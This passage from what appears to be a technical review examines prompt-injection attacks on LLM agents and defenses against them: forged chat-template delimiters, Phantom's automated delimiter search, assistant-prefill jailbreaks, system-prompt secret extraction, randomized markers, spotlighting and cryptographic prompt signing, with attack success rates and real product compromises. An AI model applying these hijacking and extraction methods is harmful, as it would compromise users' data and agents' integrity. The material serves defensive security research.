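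However, every mixture contained the target's own template, and the researchers did not try the method on closed models. The results therefore show that an agent's builder gains little by concealing which open model the agent uses, but not how well a mixture works when the right template is missing. Chang and colleagues said at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 that the attacks transfer "even to closed-source models", but their evidence for this is the table, where they used one template at a time.

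Guessing the format is cheap, though a bad guess can backfire. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) reports 5,760 trials on four closed models for a total of $1.63. The simulated application put its instructions and an outsider's document into one user message, using one of several families of role markers. The document contained a forged turn that used markers from the same family. The models received all the markers as ordinary text.

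GPT-4o mini obeyed an instruction to abandon its task in 88% of trials when the instruction had no role markers, 100% when it used the old Human and Assistant labels, and only 15% when it used ChatML, an earlier OpenAI format that Qwen's models also use. Rashidi thinks the model did not treat ChatML markers inside a message as authoritative. The application used the same markers for its own instructions, so they may also have helped the model identify where those instructions ended. The attacker's choice of format made almost no difference for the other two models. GPT-4.1 mini obeyed in at least 88% of trials with any of the markers and in every trial without them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed.

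### Searching for delimiters that work

Attackers can also look beyond existing templates. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) present Phantom, a system that searches for delimiters a particular model will accept. They assume the attacker cannot see the model's weights, system message or template, and can only send inputs and observe the results.

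Phantom starts with 78 templates collected from public sources. Language models rewrite these into 3,833 variants, and a program then makes small random changes to details such as brackets, spacing and capital letters. The result is more than 20,000 templates, too many to test one by one on a commercial service.

Deng and colleagues made the search manageable by training a small language model to compress each template into a short vector and to reconstruct a template from any such vector. Similar templates get similar vectors, so the search can move gradually from one format to another, even though the formats are strings of separate symbols.

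A method called Bayesian optimization then chooses which templates to try. It is a standard technique for problems in which each trial is expensive. After every trial, a statistical model uses the results so far to predict the success rate f(z) at each untested point z. If f* is the best rate found so far, the next trial goes to the point with the largest expected improvement,

E[max(f(z) − f*, 0)].

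This rule favors points that look promising and points that little is known about, since either might beat the best score so far. Phantom scores the 78 original templates and then takes 100 steps using this rule. It only needs to find something the model treats the same way as the hidden template, so it never has to recover the template itself.

Phantom's average attack success rate on AgentDojo was 79.76%, compared with 38.46% for ChatInject. The average covers seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and one open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2. For the closed models alone, Phantom averaged about 78.0%. Its success rate was 90.5% against GPT-4.1 and 90.7% against Gemini 3 Flash.

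The comparison with ChatInject is somewhat unequal, because Phantom could learn from repeated trials on its target. Two other baselines help show what the search added. A plain-language injection worded as a user message succeeded 39.86% of the time, and a single template borrowed from the same developer's open models succeeded 54.09% of the time. Knowing a related format therefore added about 14 percentage points, and searching added another 26.

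Nobody outside the companies can repeat the test with the true templates, so it is hard to say how much protection secrecy still provided. Attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash already succeeded about nine times in ten without the real format, so knowing it could raise the success rate by only about ten percentage points.

Phantom failed most clearly against Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it succeeded 38.77% of the time, hardly more than the ordinary-language attack at 36.52%. In AgentDojo's Workspace tasks, which involve more varied data and more steps, it succeeded only 9.74% of the time. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to follow complicated instructions, including the attacker's. Against the next version, Gemini 3 Flash, the ordinary-language attack dropped to 3.50% while Phantom rose above 90%, which suggests that Google's secrecy about the format was not the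 reason for the earlier failure.

Secrecy does make an attack take more work. Finding the best templates for all the Workspace tasks took about 184 million tokens. A smaller version of the search used 63 million, because it scored templates with a harmless test of whether the model accepted an invented turn as part of the conversation. It did almost as well as the full search on most models, but only half as well on Gemini 3 Flash. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits on requests, or software that looks for unusual activity, could obstruct a search.

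Spafford claimed that hiding details gives defenders a chance to catch an attacker searching for them, but that benefit is probably modest here. An attacker can run the search on their own documents, using a harmless test that contains no malicious request for a monitor to notice. The victim's provider may see nothing unusual until the finished attack arrives in an email.

Templates that other developers publish also help the attacker's search, and a company cannot prevent this by hiding its own. On Alibaba's Qwen-Flash, Deng and colleagues ran ten searches that each began with only ten templates and took 200 steps. These averaged 47.66% on the Workspace tasks, compared with 55.84% for a search that began with all 78 templates and took 100 steps.

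Phantom also worked on real products. Deng and colleagues tried it on 942 commercial agents in the infrastructure of a large technology company and found about 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. They hid the forged turns in web pages, image metadata and source code, and got agents to run commands or disclose private data. In one case they posted a comment on a public web page and asked AgentBay, an agent service on Alibaba's cloud, to summarize it. The agent obeyed the comment, which gave the attacker control of its cloud desktop.

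The 70 vulnerabilities among 942 agents show that delimiters found by trial and error can cause serious harm outside a benchmark. The figure is not a success rate against hidden templates, because the fault may lie in an agent's software as well as in its model.

### Interfaces that add the real delimiters

Software developers usually reach a closed model through an interface called an API. Their program sends a list of messages, which the provider then formats. The list normally includes the model's earlier replies, because the model doesn't remember them. But a developer can also include an assistant message that the model never wrote.

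Zhu and colleagues carried out their jailbreak on models whose special tokens they did not know. They wrote the beginning of a compliant reply, labeled it as an assistant message and sent it with the request. The provider's software then put genuine delimiters around it. GPT-4.1 complied with 55.5% of the unsafe requests, up from 23.4% when asked directly, and Claude Opus 4 complied with 59.1%, up from 23.6%.

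Among the open-weight models they tested on Poe and HuggingChat, a similar service run by Hugging Face, the two Llama models did worse than this. But Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Microsoft's Phi-4 all complied less often than either closed model, even though anyone could read their templates. An older method that only rewrites requests in persuasive language worked better than delimiters against GPT-4.1, succeeding 67.5% of the time. Against Claude Opus 4, it succeeded 38.4% of the time.

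In this attack, the person making the API call wants the harmful answer. The supplier who emails someone else's assistant can't set a message's role, and the email arrives as tool output. The attack therefore shows that secrecy does little to protect a developer against its own customers, but it is weaker evidence about planted text. Outsiders could use the same attack if an application let them alter the stored conversation. To prevent this, a provider would have to check whether the model wrote each assistant message, and hiding the delimiters would not help with that.

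### Evidence from newer models

Nearly all of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published tests of forged chat templates on OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable or Google's Gemini 4. The closest evidence comes from models at least one generation older.

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 attack other models, record what worked and reuse it. It started with an empty library of strategies and came up with forged role delimiters without anyone suggesting them. By the end of its training, the library held 29 successful examples of a forged user turn. Eighteen were against GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, and the others included some against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

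Forged delimiters still worked on closed models released in 2025, but they were no longer the best method. The library held 50 examples of a strategy that needs no role delimiters and presents the harmful step as a compulsory procedure on an official-looking website. In their instructions for choosing a strategy, Wang and colleagues also wrote that frontier models filter role markers, while weak ones often do not.

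The finished system then had up to ten attempts at each of 30 AgentDojo cases, with no restrictions on strategy. It succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1, 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only one case against Claude Opus 4.5. All four models have unpublished templates, so secrecy can't explain the differences among them. Training is a much more likely explanation, especially since most of the attacker's methods did not depend on the template.

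The results of a public competition are more favorable to closed models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts on 13 frontier models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers also released 95 attacks that had succeeded against a Qwen model, none of which worked on any closed model.

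Those 95 attacks show that success against an open model doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but they are weak evidence for hiding templates. The organizers released them as a set of attacks that had failed to transfer, so we can't tell from the number how many others did transfer. Participants could use any kind of injection, and an attack might have failed against a closed model because of the model's training, its filters or the attack's wording. A proper test of secrecy would require two copies of the same model, one with a published template and one with a secret template.

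### What secrecy costs the developer

Zhu and colleagues accept that hiding a model's internals reduces the threat from special tokens, because attackers don't know which ones to target. They still advise against relying on secrecy, calling security through obscurity poor practice and contrary to open science. The practical drawbacks depend a good deal on how a company releases its models.

Keeping the format secret makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws like those reported in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examined the tokenizer settings of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. The usual protection is an option that turns special tokens in untrusted text into ordinary ones, but it covers only tokens that the settings declare to be special. Of the 67 distinct configurations, 33 did not declare the tokens that mark tool calls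 and tool results, which affected 255 of the 400 models. Even with the protection on, text in an email could forge the end of a tool result.

The researchers could find this gap because the settings were public. A closed model might have the same gap, and only its developer's staff could notice it. The developer can recover part of the benefit of public settings by hiring auditors under a confidentiality agreement. But a small group of auditors will rarely compare 67 configurations from competing companies, and that comparison showed how common the mistake was.

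Publication also carries a risk, since attackers can read the same settings. Every application that uses one of the 255 models is exposed until someone corrects its configuration, and many of the people who run those applications may never hear of the problem. A developer that keeps its format private can repair a gap on its own servers before outsiders learn of it. This is an advantage only if the developer is looking for gaps. Otherwise, secrecy gives it a false sense of security.

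Third-party hosting makes secrecy harder. A company that runs someone else's model needs the exact template, so each new host adds employees, servers and logs that could leak it. Hosts also differ in how careful they are. When Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on Poe and HuggingChat, neither service removed special tokens from users' messages. A developer that uses outside hosts would do better to require them to block the tokens than to ask them to keep the tokens secret.

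Developers of open-weight models can hardly keep the format secret, since users need the template. A company with both open and closed models has to consider what its open models reveal about its closed ones. Deng and colleagues' attacks worked better with one borrowed template than with ordinary language, and on AgentDojo the gpt-oss template raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%. The company could give its closed models an unrelated format, but it would then have to maintain two sets of training data and software, and attackers might still find a close enough format by searching.

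Secrecy costs the least for a company that serves its models only from its own machines and has never released a related one. It spends almost nothing by leaving the template unpublished, and attackers will have to put some effort into guessing it. If the template leaks, though, the developer has to pay to retrain the model and move its customers to the new version.

A developer may not know when to start replacing a secret format that has been compromised. Using a stolen password often leaves traces, such as a login from an unfamiliar place, but an attacker who has worked out a chat template, or found a good substitute, can test it in private conversations that look much like anyone else's.

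## Changing the markers for every request

A developer that generates new markers for every request does not need to detect leaks of old ones, because they no longer work. Programmers tried the same idea about twenty years ago to stop attackers from inserting commands into ordinary software. It worked fairly well there, but for a reason that does not apply to language models.

### Random keys in ordinary software

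In a code-injection attack, an attacker sends machine instructions to a program as data, then exploits a bug to make the processor run them. *Countering Code-Injection Attacks With Instruction-Set Randomization* (Kc, Keromytis and Prevelakis, 2003) proposed scrambling a program's instructions with a secret key. The processor unscrambles each instruction just before running it. An attacker without the key can't scramble the injected instructions to match, so unscrambling turns them into nonsense and the program usually crashes.

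*SQLrand* (Boyd and Keromytis, 2004) applied the idea to databases. An application adds a secret number to every command word in its own queries. A program between the application and the database accepts only command words that carry the number, then removes it and passes the query on. An injected command lacks the number, so the query fails.

Attackers of such systems tried to find the keys. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) studied a related defense that loads parts of a program at random places in memory. On the 32-bit computers of the time, the part they needed had only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible positions, and the web server they attacked kept it in the same position after each crash. They found the position by trial and error in under four minutes on average. They calculated that choosing a new position after every failed guess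 would only have doubled the attacker's work.

In *Where's the FEEB?*, Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005) attacked a server whose instructions were scrambled with a key. They worked out the key a little at a time by watching how the server reacted to each guess, and in about six minutes they learned enough of it to take over the server. Changing the key after each crash would have stopped them by making what they had already learned useless.

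A large number of possible keys protects against blind guessing, and changing the key often protects against an attacker who learns from each attempt. A program can easily do both for the markers in a prompt. But the older defenses also relied on a machine that could not act on a command without the key, whereas a language model can obey a line in an email that contains no marker.

### Polymorphic prompt assembling

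Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, built a defense around random boundary markers. They call it polymorphic prompt assembling and tested it on an agent that summarizes whatever text a user supplies. For each request, the application

1. picks a pair of opening and closing markers at random from a fixed list,
2. puts the user's text between them,
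3. picks a wording for the system prompt,
4. writes the chosen markers into that prompt, which tells the model where the user's text lies and to ignore any instructions in it, and
5. joins the two parts and sends them to the model.

All this takes about 0.06 milliseconds and requires no change to the model.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker may know the method and the whole list, but not which pair the application will pick. Suppose the list has n pairs and the attacker copies one of them into the text. The guess is right with probability 1/n, and the calculation assumes, pessimistically, that a right guess always succeeds. The guess is wrong with probability (n − 1)/n, but the model may still obey the attacker's instruction. If p is the average chance of that, the attack succeeds with probability

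P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) p,

which is the same as

P = p + (1 − p)/n.

In the second form, adding markers reduces (1 − p)/n, the attacker's extra chance of success from guessing, but does not change p. The table gives P for several values of p and n.

| Number of markers | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, known to the attacker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 84 | 2.2% | 6.1% | 21.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
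| Unlimited | 1% | 5% | 20% |

With 84 markers and a p of 5%, adding an unlimited number of markers would lower the attacker's chance from 6.1% to 5%. Halving p instead would lower it to 3.7%.

For an attacker who has never seen the list, Wang and colleagues drop the guessing term but still multiply p by (n − 1)/n. This can't be right, because a list with a single secret marker (n = 1) would then stop every attack. Without that factor, the attacker's chance of success is p.

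The researchers tried to reduce p. They began with 100 pairs of markers, from plain brackets to emoji, and tested them against variants of the 20 most effective attacks in their collection. They kept the 20 pairs that let through fewer than 20% of attacks and had a language model generate variations of them over several rounds. This produced 84 pairs that each let through at most 10% of attacks, with an average of no more than 5%.

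The best markers were long, repeated ordinary keyboard symbols in a regular pattern, and included a label such as "BEGIN". Markers of ten or more characters consistently worked better than shorter ones. Emoji markers never got the attack success rate below 10%, possibly because the model treated them as decoration. These features make the boundary clearer, but they don't make a marker harder to guess for an attacker who knows the list.

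The wording of the system prompt made an even larger difference. Wang and colleagues tested five wordings on GPT-3.5 with the same list of random markers. Attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time with the best wording and 94.6% of the time with the worst, which was written like a military alert and declared a "valid input zone".

In the main test, they combined their best markers and wording and ran 1,200 attacks of 12 kinds, each five times, on four models. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. When the attack was a request to play a role, it succeeded 33.4% of the time on Llama.

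These rates are low, but the test had no matching runs without the defense or with one fixed marker, so it can't show how much of the protection came from randomness. The attacks were taken or adapted from earlier research, which makes them a weak test of the defense against an attacker who has studied it.

### From a list to a fresh marker

The list of 84 pairs is public, and a leaked pair will be used again. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* replaces the list with a new pair for every request. The program combines the current time, a session number and a 16-byte nonce, then runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. It places 24 characters of that string inside a long marker labeled "BEGIN" or "END".

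There are 2⁹⁶ possible strings, so blind guessing is practically impossible. The protection comes from the nonce, because anyone who obtains all three inputs, perhaps from a server log, can compute the marker. The paper therefore recommends adding a secret key to the hash.

By Wang and colleagues' formula, going from 84 known markers to 2⁹⁶ can lower an attack's success rate by at most 1/84, or 1.2 percentage points. The measured improvement was much larger. One attack, which used urgent language and replaced letters with digits to disguise its words, succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B in 88 of 100 trials with markers from the list and in 38 of 100 with fresh ones. A second attack fell from nine successes to none.

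Unpredictability is a poor explanation for the 50-point drop, because the disguised attack was a fixed text that included no guess at the marker. No marker leaked in any of these trials, either.

The markers' appearance may explain the improvement. The fresh markers all follow the same long, labeled pattern, while the list contains many different designs, and Wang and colleagues had already found that design matters. One could test this by generating a single marker in the new style and using it for every request, a comparison the paper did not include. If the attack still succeeded about 38% of the time, randomness would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

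The result also depends on the model. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack succeeded in 45 of 100 trials with the list (95% confidence interval 36% to 55%) and 38 of 100 with fresh markers (29% to 48%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With markers from the same list, Llama-3.3-70B resisted about 92% of Wang and colleagues' attacks in the original test but only 12% of the disguised ones. The p in the formula therefore depends on the combination of marker, prompt, model and attack, and a low value measured on old attacks is little evidence that p will be low for a new one.

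The paper tested 14 more inputs, including a harmless one, with 30 trials in each mode. An attack that split its instruction into pieces fell from 26 successes to 4, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Another, which mixed several techniques, fell from 12 to 6. The paper gives the margin of error for 30 trials as about nine percentage points when the success rate is 50%, but that is roughly one standard error. Its own formula for a 95% interval gives about 17 points. With that margin, the drop from 12 to 6 could be due to chance.

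### When the model reveals its markers

A model can repeat anything in its input, including the markers. In one test, an attack put imitation markers in the text to get the model to reveal the real ones. The model revealed them in 14 of 30 trials with the list and in none with fresh markers. But when the attack was a direct request to repeat the markers, the model revealed them in all 30 trials with each method.

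*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, a study from November 2026, shows how common such leaks are. The researchers put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. The models were available through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then posed as a user and tried to get the code.

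The agent obtained the code from 296 of the models. Every attempt on another 50 failed, and 17 could not be tested, for instance because they only handled audio. More than half of the successful attempts involved a language other than English, usually through a request to translate or paraphrase into French. The agent got the code from 59 models while working alone for one stretch of about five and a half hours.

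A code of this length has roughly 95 bits of entropy, which makes it about as hard to guess as one of the hashed markers, but the agent didn't have to guess it. A boundary marker is harder to keep secret than the code, since the model has to use it and may have no instruction to hide it.

The study measured whether each model failed at least once, after as many attempts as the agent chose to make. The catalog also includes many small or specialized models. The agent typed directly into the chat, whereas the supplier who emails someone else's assistant has fewer chances and may never see a reply. The result is therefore strongest for applications in which the user is the attacker.

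Amazon Web Services ran into the problem with a similar defense. Its guide *Prompt Engineering Best Practices to Avoid Prompt Injection Attacks on Modern LLMs* recommends "salted" tags, whose names contain a random string chosen for each session. The application wraps its own instructions, rather than untrusted text, in these tags and tells the model to obey only what is inside them.

The guide warns that a model may use the tags in its answers and so reveal the random string. A user who learns the string can write a tag that the model has been told to obey, which could make a forgery more effective than it would be without the defense. To prevent this, Amazon puts all the instructions in a single pair of tags named with only the random string. The guide reports that this stopped the model from revealing the string, but models leaked so many codes in the OpenRouter study that a developer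 shouldn't rely on it.

How much a leak matters depends on how long the marker stays in use. If the application uses one marker for a whole session, a user can ask the model for it in one message and forge it in the next. If the application generates a new marker for each request, a leaked marker has already expired by the time the user sends another message.

Agents complicate this, because a single request can lead to dozens of calls to the model. Suppose the email assistant uses the same markers for everything it reads while handling one request. A malicious email could get it to open a link with the marker in the address, and the attacker's server could return a page containing the same marker. The model still has to follow the instruction to open the link, but it may do that more readily than it would forward an inbox.

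Using a new marker for every call to the model would close this gap. The application would have to rewrap all earlier emails and tool results on each call, since the model might otherwise still treat the old markers as valid. This can raise the bill, because some providers charge less for input that begins exactly like a recent request, and changing a marker near the beginning loses the discount.

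An application can also search each reply for the current marker and block the reply if it finds it. This catches exact copies, but an attacker could ask for the marker backwards or with a space after every character. Even a perfect filter would not stop attacks that need no marker, such as Willison's request for a panda poem.

### How much fixed markers achieve

If randomness only removes successful guesses, a fixed marker should do about as well against attacks that don't copy it. Microsoft's research on "spotlighting" supports this. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared three ways of making untrusted text stand out:

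- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking also puts a marker between the words, for example by replacing every space with a caret.
- Encoding converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

In each case, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the text. The researchers tested the methods on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to ignore the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the whole reply was the keyword.

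On GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate, from about 60%. Datamarking lowered it to 3.1% when the model summarized documents and 8.0% when it answered questions about them. Encoding lowered it the most, to 0.0% and 1.8%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread encoded text and did much worse on ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

All these gains came without random markers. Hines and colleagues found that the choice of character made little difference to datamarking, and admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting works. Unlike delimiting, datamarking changes the attacker's own sentence before it reaches the model, so the model no longer receives an ordinary instruction, even if the attacker could have predicted the caret.

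Hines and colleagues considered an attacker who has read the entire system prompt. They advised against delimiting because such an attacker could copy the markers, and recommended generating a new random datamarking string before each call. Five characters drawn at random from the 32 punctuation marks on a standard keyboard can form 32⁵ strings, so a guess has about one chance in 34 million of being right. They did not test random strings separately.

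They also noticed that an attacker who knows the method could write an instruction without spaces, leaving nowhere to put the carets. They solved this by inserting the markers at random places between tokens. Here randomness protects the transformation itself, as well as making the marker hard to guess.

For encoding, they warned against letter substitution ciphers such as ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. An attacker could apply ROT13 to a command in advance, and the application's encoding would then make it readable again. They preferred base64 because an attacker has much less control over the output. Base64 is public and has no key, so its protection comes entirely from how it changes the text.

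The keyword attacks were simple, and none adapted to the defense. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticizes spotlighting for this and warns that adaptive attacks can overcome such defenses.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026, tested newer models on more realistic work. It gave agents computer tasks, such as fixing programs and organizing files, and hid instructions in the files and messages the agents came across. It tested defenses on 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks, chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. The five models ranged from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time.

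One defense put fixed markers around everything the agent read and labeled the type of source, such as a file. It lowered the attacks' average success rate by 32.5 percentage points and helped all five models. An attacker who knew the defense could have copied these markers exactly, but the attacks were not written to do so.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this defense as purely structural, but it also added a line after each item telling the model not to follow instructions from untrusted data. That line may account for much of the defense's effect. Another defense put the user's task in brackets, told the model to obey only the bracketed text and repeated the rule after every item. It lowered the attack success rate by 43.9 percentage points, to 14.3%, without marking the untrusted text.

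The comparison is rough because the researchers ran these defenses on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models, and the runs without a defense did not always cover the same tasks. The markers also made agents less likely to complete the user's task. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell by 3.6 percentage points, and Gemma-3-12B's fell by 18.3.

Randomizing boundary markers is still worthwhile for an application that already uses them. It adds almost no overhead and stops an attacker from copying the closing marker, which is the easiest attack on a fixed one. But a clear marker and a well-placed reminder will probably help more than a longer random string.

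### Randomizing the role delimiters

Role delimiters are harder to change than boundary markers because the model has to learn the new delimiters. Its refusals of harmful requests may also not carry over, because it learned them in conversations that used the old delimiters.

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested how changing the template affects models' responses to 520 harmful instructions. It counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The attack success rate for Llama-3-8B was 1.1% with its normal template and 65.4% without any role delimiters. When a second model judged whether the replies were actually harmful, the rate without delimiters was 50.0%.

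Replacing the delimiters did much less damage to Llama-3 than removing them. Its rate was 1.3% with OpenAI's ChatML and 1.2% with the simple template of Vicuna, an open chat model. Vicuna did worse, with its rate rising from 5.6% with its own template to 52.3% with ChatML and 90.6% with no delimiters. Some models' safety training evidently carries over to an unfamiliar format, but a developer would have to test whether its own model's does.

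An average over two replacement formats can also hide bad ones. Shen and colleagues searched for templates that made models answer harmful questions. The best template from 100 rounds of search, which changed only the delimiters, raised Llama-2-7B's rate of answering them from 0% to 55.2%. Random delimiters would presumably do less harm than ones chosen to be harmful, but a service that draws millions of formats a day will use some that nobody has tested.

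Unfamiliar delimiters can also make a model less useful. When Shen and colleagues repeated the *ChatBug* replacements, Llama-3-8B still gave few harmful answers (5.8% with ChatML and 1.5% with Vicuna's template), but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 27.9% and 11.3%, respectively. Customers would notice the lower accuracy on every request, even when no one was attacking them.

A developer would therefore have to train the model on changing delimiters before using them. Jiang and colleagues tried something similar by training Vicuna on examples of their own attacks. After five passes through the examples, the attack success rate with ChatML was still 35.3%. After twenty, the rates with ChatML and with no delimiters were both zero. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 6.28 to 6.02.

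That experiment used one small model and tested it on the kinds of change it had trained on, so it doesn't show that a model can learn to accept any delimiter. The loss of quality might be smaller if the developer varied the format from the beginning instead of repairing the model afterwards. Shen and colleagues recommend training on varied templates but have not tested this.

The model has to accept only the delimiters chosen for the current request and treat all others as ordinary text, including those used in earlier requests. A model that treats every plausible marker as genuine is easier to fool with a forged one.

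One way to do this would be to keep the familiar delimiters and add a random string to each. Trusted software would state the string at the beginning of the input, where text from an email can't appear. The model would learn to ignore forged delimiters by training on conversations that include both delimiters with the correct string and forgeries with a wrong or missing one. This would preserve the format that the safety training depends on. But a forged delimiter would differ from a real one only in its string, so the model would have to compare strings reliably over a long conversation.

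Another way would be to build delimiters from spare special tokens. With 100 spare tokens and five in each delimiter, there would be 100⁵, or ten billion, possible delimiters. The model would have to learn to use all the spare tokens, and the input would again need a trusted place to state the valid combination. Everyone who hosts the model would have to implement the scheme correctly and use the same random combination in every earlier turn of the conversation.

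To evaluate either design, a developer would have to measure how often the model obeys a delimiter with the wrong string. The developer should also compare the results with those of a model trained on the same number of forgeries but with a fixed delimiter. Otherwise, the developer might attribute an improvement to randomness when it came from the training. The hashed boundary markers may similarly have succeeded because of their appearance.

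Like secrecy, randomization would add little where software already prevents outside text from becoming special tokens. It would be more useful as a backup when that protection fails. For example, in the 255 models whose settings leave the markers for tool calls and results undeclared, an email can contain a real end-of-result token, but the sender could not know the random string that should accompany that token.

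## Signing parts of the prompt for the model to read

Unlike a random marker, a cryptographic tag depends on every character of the text it covers, so it can reveal whether somebody has changed that text. Since 2024, several researchers have proposed putting such tags, or something similar, into prompts in the hope that the model will give the user's words more authority than a stranger's.

### What a valid tag proves

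With a message authentication code, the sender and the receiver share a secret key, K, and the tag for a message m is t = MAC(K, m). The most common type, HMAC, builds the tag from a hash function H:

HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m)),

where ‖ means "followed by" and K₁ and K₂ are two versions of the key. The second hash is there because, with many hash functions, anyone who knows H(K ‖ m) can work out the hash for a longer message beginning with m, even without the key.

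A valid MAC proves that someone with the key made the tag for exactly this message. It can't prove which keyholder made it, since the receiver could have done so too. A digital signature can prove who signed, because it uses two keys. The signer keeps a private key for signing and publishes another for checking, so anyone can check a signature but only the signer can make one. A MAC is enough for a company that tags and checks its own prompts, but signatures are better for prompts that pass between companies.

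Cryptographers call a scheme unforgeable if an attacker who can get valid tags for any messages they choose still has only a negligible chance of making a valid tag for a new message. Prompts need this level of protection because a supplier who emails the assistant chooses text that the assistant's software will sign.

### Binding a message to its place

A tag on the text alone is not enough. An attacker who could edit the stored conversation might move the supplier's email into a user message, tag and all, and the tag would still be valid. The tag therefore has to cover the message's role and place as well as its words. For message number i in session s, with role rᵢ and text xᵢ, the software can compute

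tᵢ = MAC(K, s ‖ i ‖ rᵢ ‖ xᵢ).

| Field | Attack it stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Alteration | Changing "Thursday" to "Friday" in the supplier's email |
| Role | Relabeling | Presenting the email as a user message |
| Session | Replay | Copying the user's "yes, send it" from last week's conversation into today's |
| Position | Reordering | Moving that "yes" so that it answers a different question |

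The fields need fixed lengths or clear separators. Otherwise session 1 at position 12 and session 11 at position 2 would both give "112", and a tag for one would be valid for the other.

Position numbers don't reveal that someone has deleted the latest messages. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this for business procedures by signing the total number of steps at the start. Each block of instructions also contains a hash of the next one. In a test on a signed list of five steps, software that checked only the opening signature accepted versions with two blocks swapped, a single byte changed or an extra block at the end. Software that also checked the chain of hashes caught all three. Nobody knows in advance how long a chat will be, so a chat server would have to remember the latest position instead.

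AI companies have already had trouble with missing fields. Their models reason privately before answering, and the companies send this reasoning to the customer's program in encrypted, authenticated blocks. The program returns the blocks with its next request, so the company doesn't have to store them. The cryptographer Matthew Green experimented with the blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rejected every block he had altered, but accepted unaltered ones in the wrong order, in other sessions and from another account. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers.

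In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness at Google and turned it into a working attack. They gave a strong model's blocks to a weaker model from the same company and got it to write out the hidden reasoning. Developers had posted many such blocks in public logs without knowing what they contained. The researchers recovered 182 credentials, including passwords and API keys, from 315,320 of these blocks.

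The attacks worked without breaking the encryption. The tags correctly showed that the company had produced the blocks, but did not tie them to one conversation, as a session field would have. In a blog post about the paper, Willison (2026) writes that the companies acknowledged the report and that the researchers could not repeat their attacks afterwards. Anthropic describes a stricter rule for some accounts, under which its API returns an error if anyone has changed the system prompt, tools or messages that came before a reasoning block.

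### Signed-Prompt

The earliest of three proposals for prompts themselves is the simplest. Suo (2024), in *Signed-Prompt*, considers an assistant that can delete files and emails, and protects the command to delete as follows:

1. An encoder reads the authorized user's instruction and replaces "delete", or any phrase that means the same, with a made-up word.
2. The application passes the rewritten instruction to the model, along with any outside text.
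3. The model translates the made-up word into a real deletion command and the ordinary word "delete" into an invalid one.
4. Another program carries out the command.

Suo built one version by giving GPT-4 instructions and another by fine-tuning ChatGLM-6B, a small open model. The test commands came in four groups: direct requests, requests in several languages, varied wordings, and hints such as "I want this file disappear". Neither version deleted anything in response to attackers' commands, which used ordinary words. GPT-4 carried out all of the users' signed commands. ChatGLM-6B carried out 86.67% of the direct requests, 73.34% of those in several languages, and all of those in the other two groups.

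Suo does not give the sample sizes, though the percentages would fit groups of 30. If an attack fails 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%. Suo also did not try an adaptive attack, such as tricking the model into revealing the made-up word or accepting the ordinary one.

The made-up word in Signed-Prompt is a password that the model checks, not a signature. It is the same whichever file the user wants to delete, so anyone who learns it can use it to delete any file. A six-letter word is hard to guess because there are about 309 million possibilities, but models often leak secrets from their prompts.

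The encoder is another weak point because it is also a language model and has to interpret what people mean. If the user pastes a stranger's email into a request, the encoder may replace the stranger's "delete" as well as the user's.

### FATH

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, do not ask the model to ignore injected instructions. The model may respond to them, as long as it puts the response where software will throw it away. For each request:

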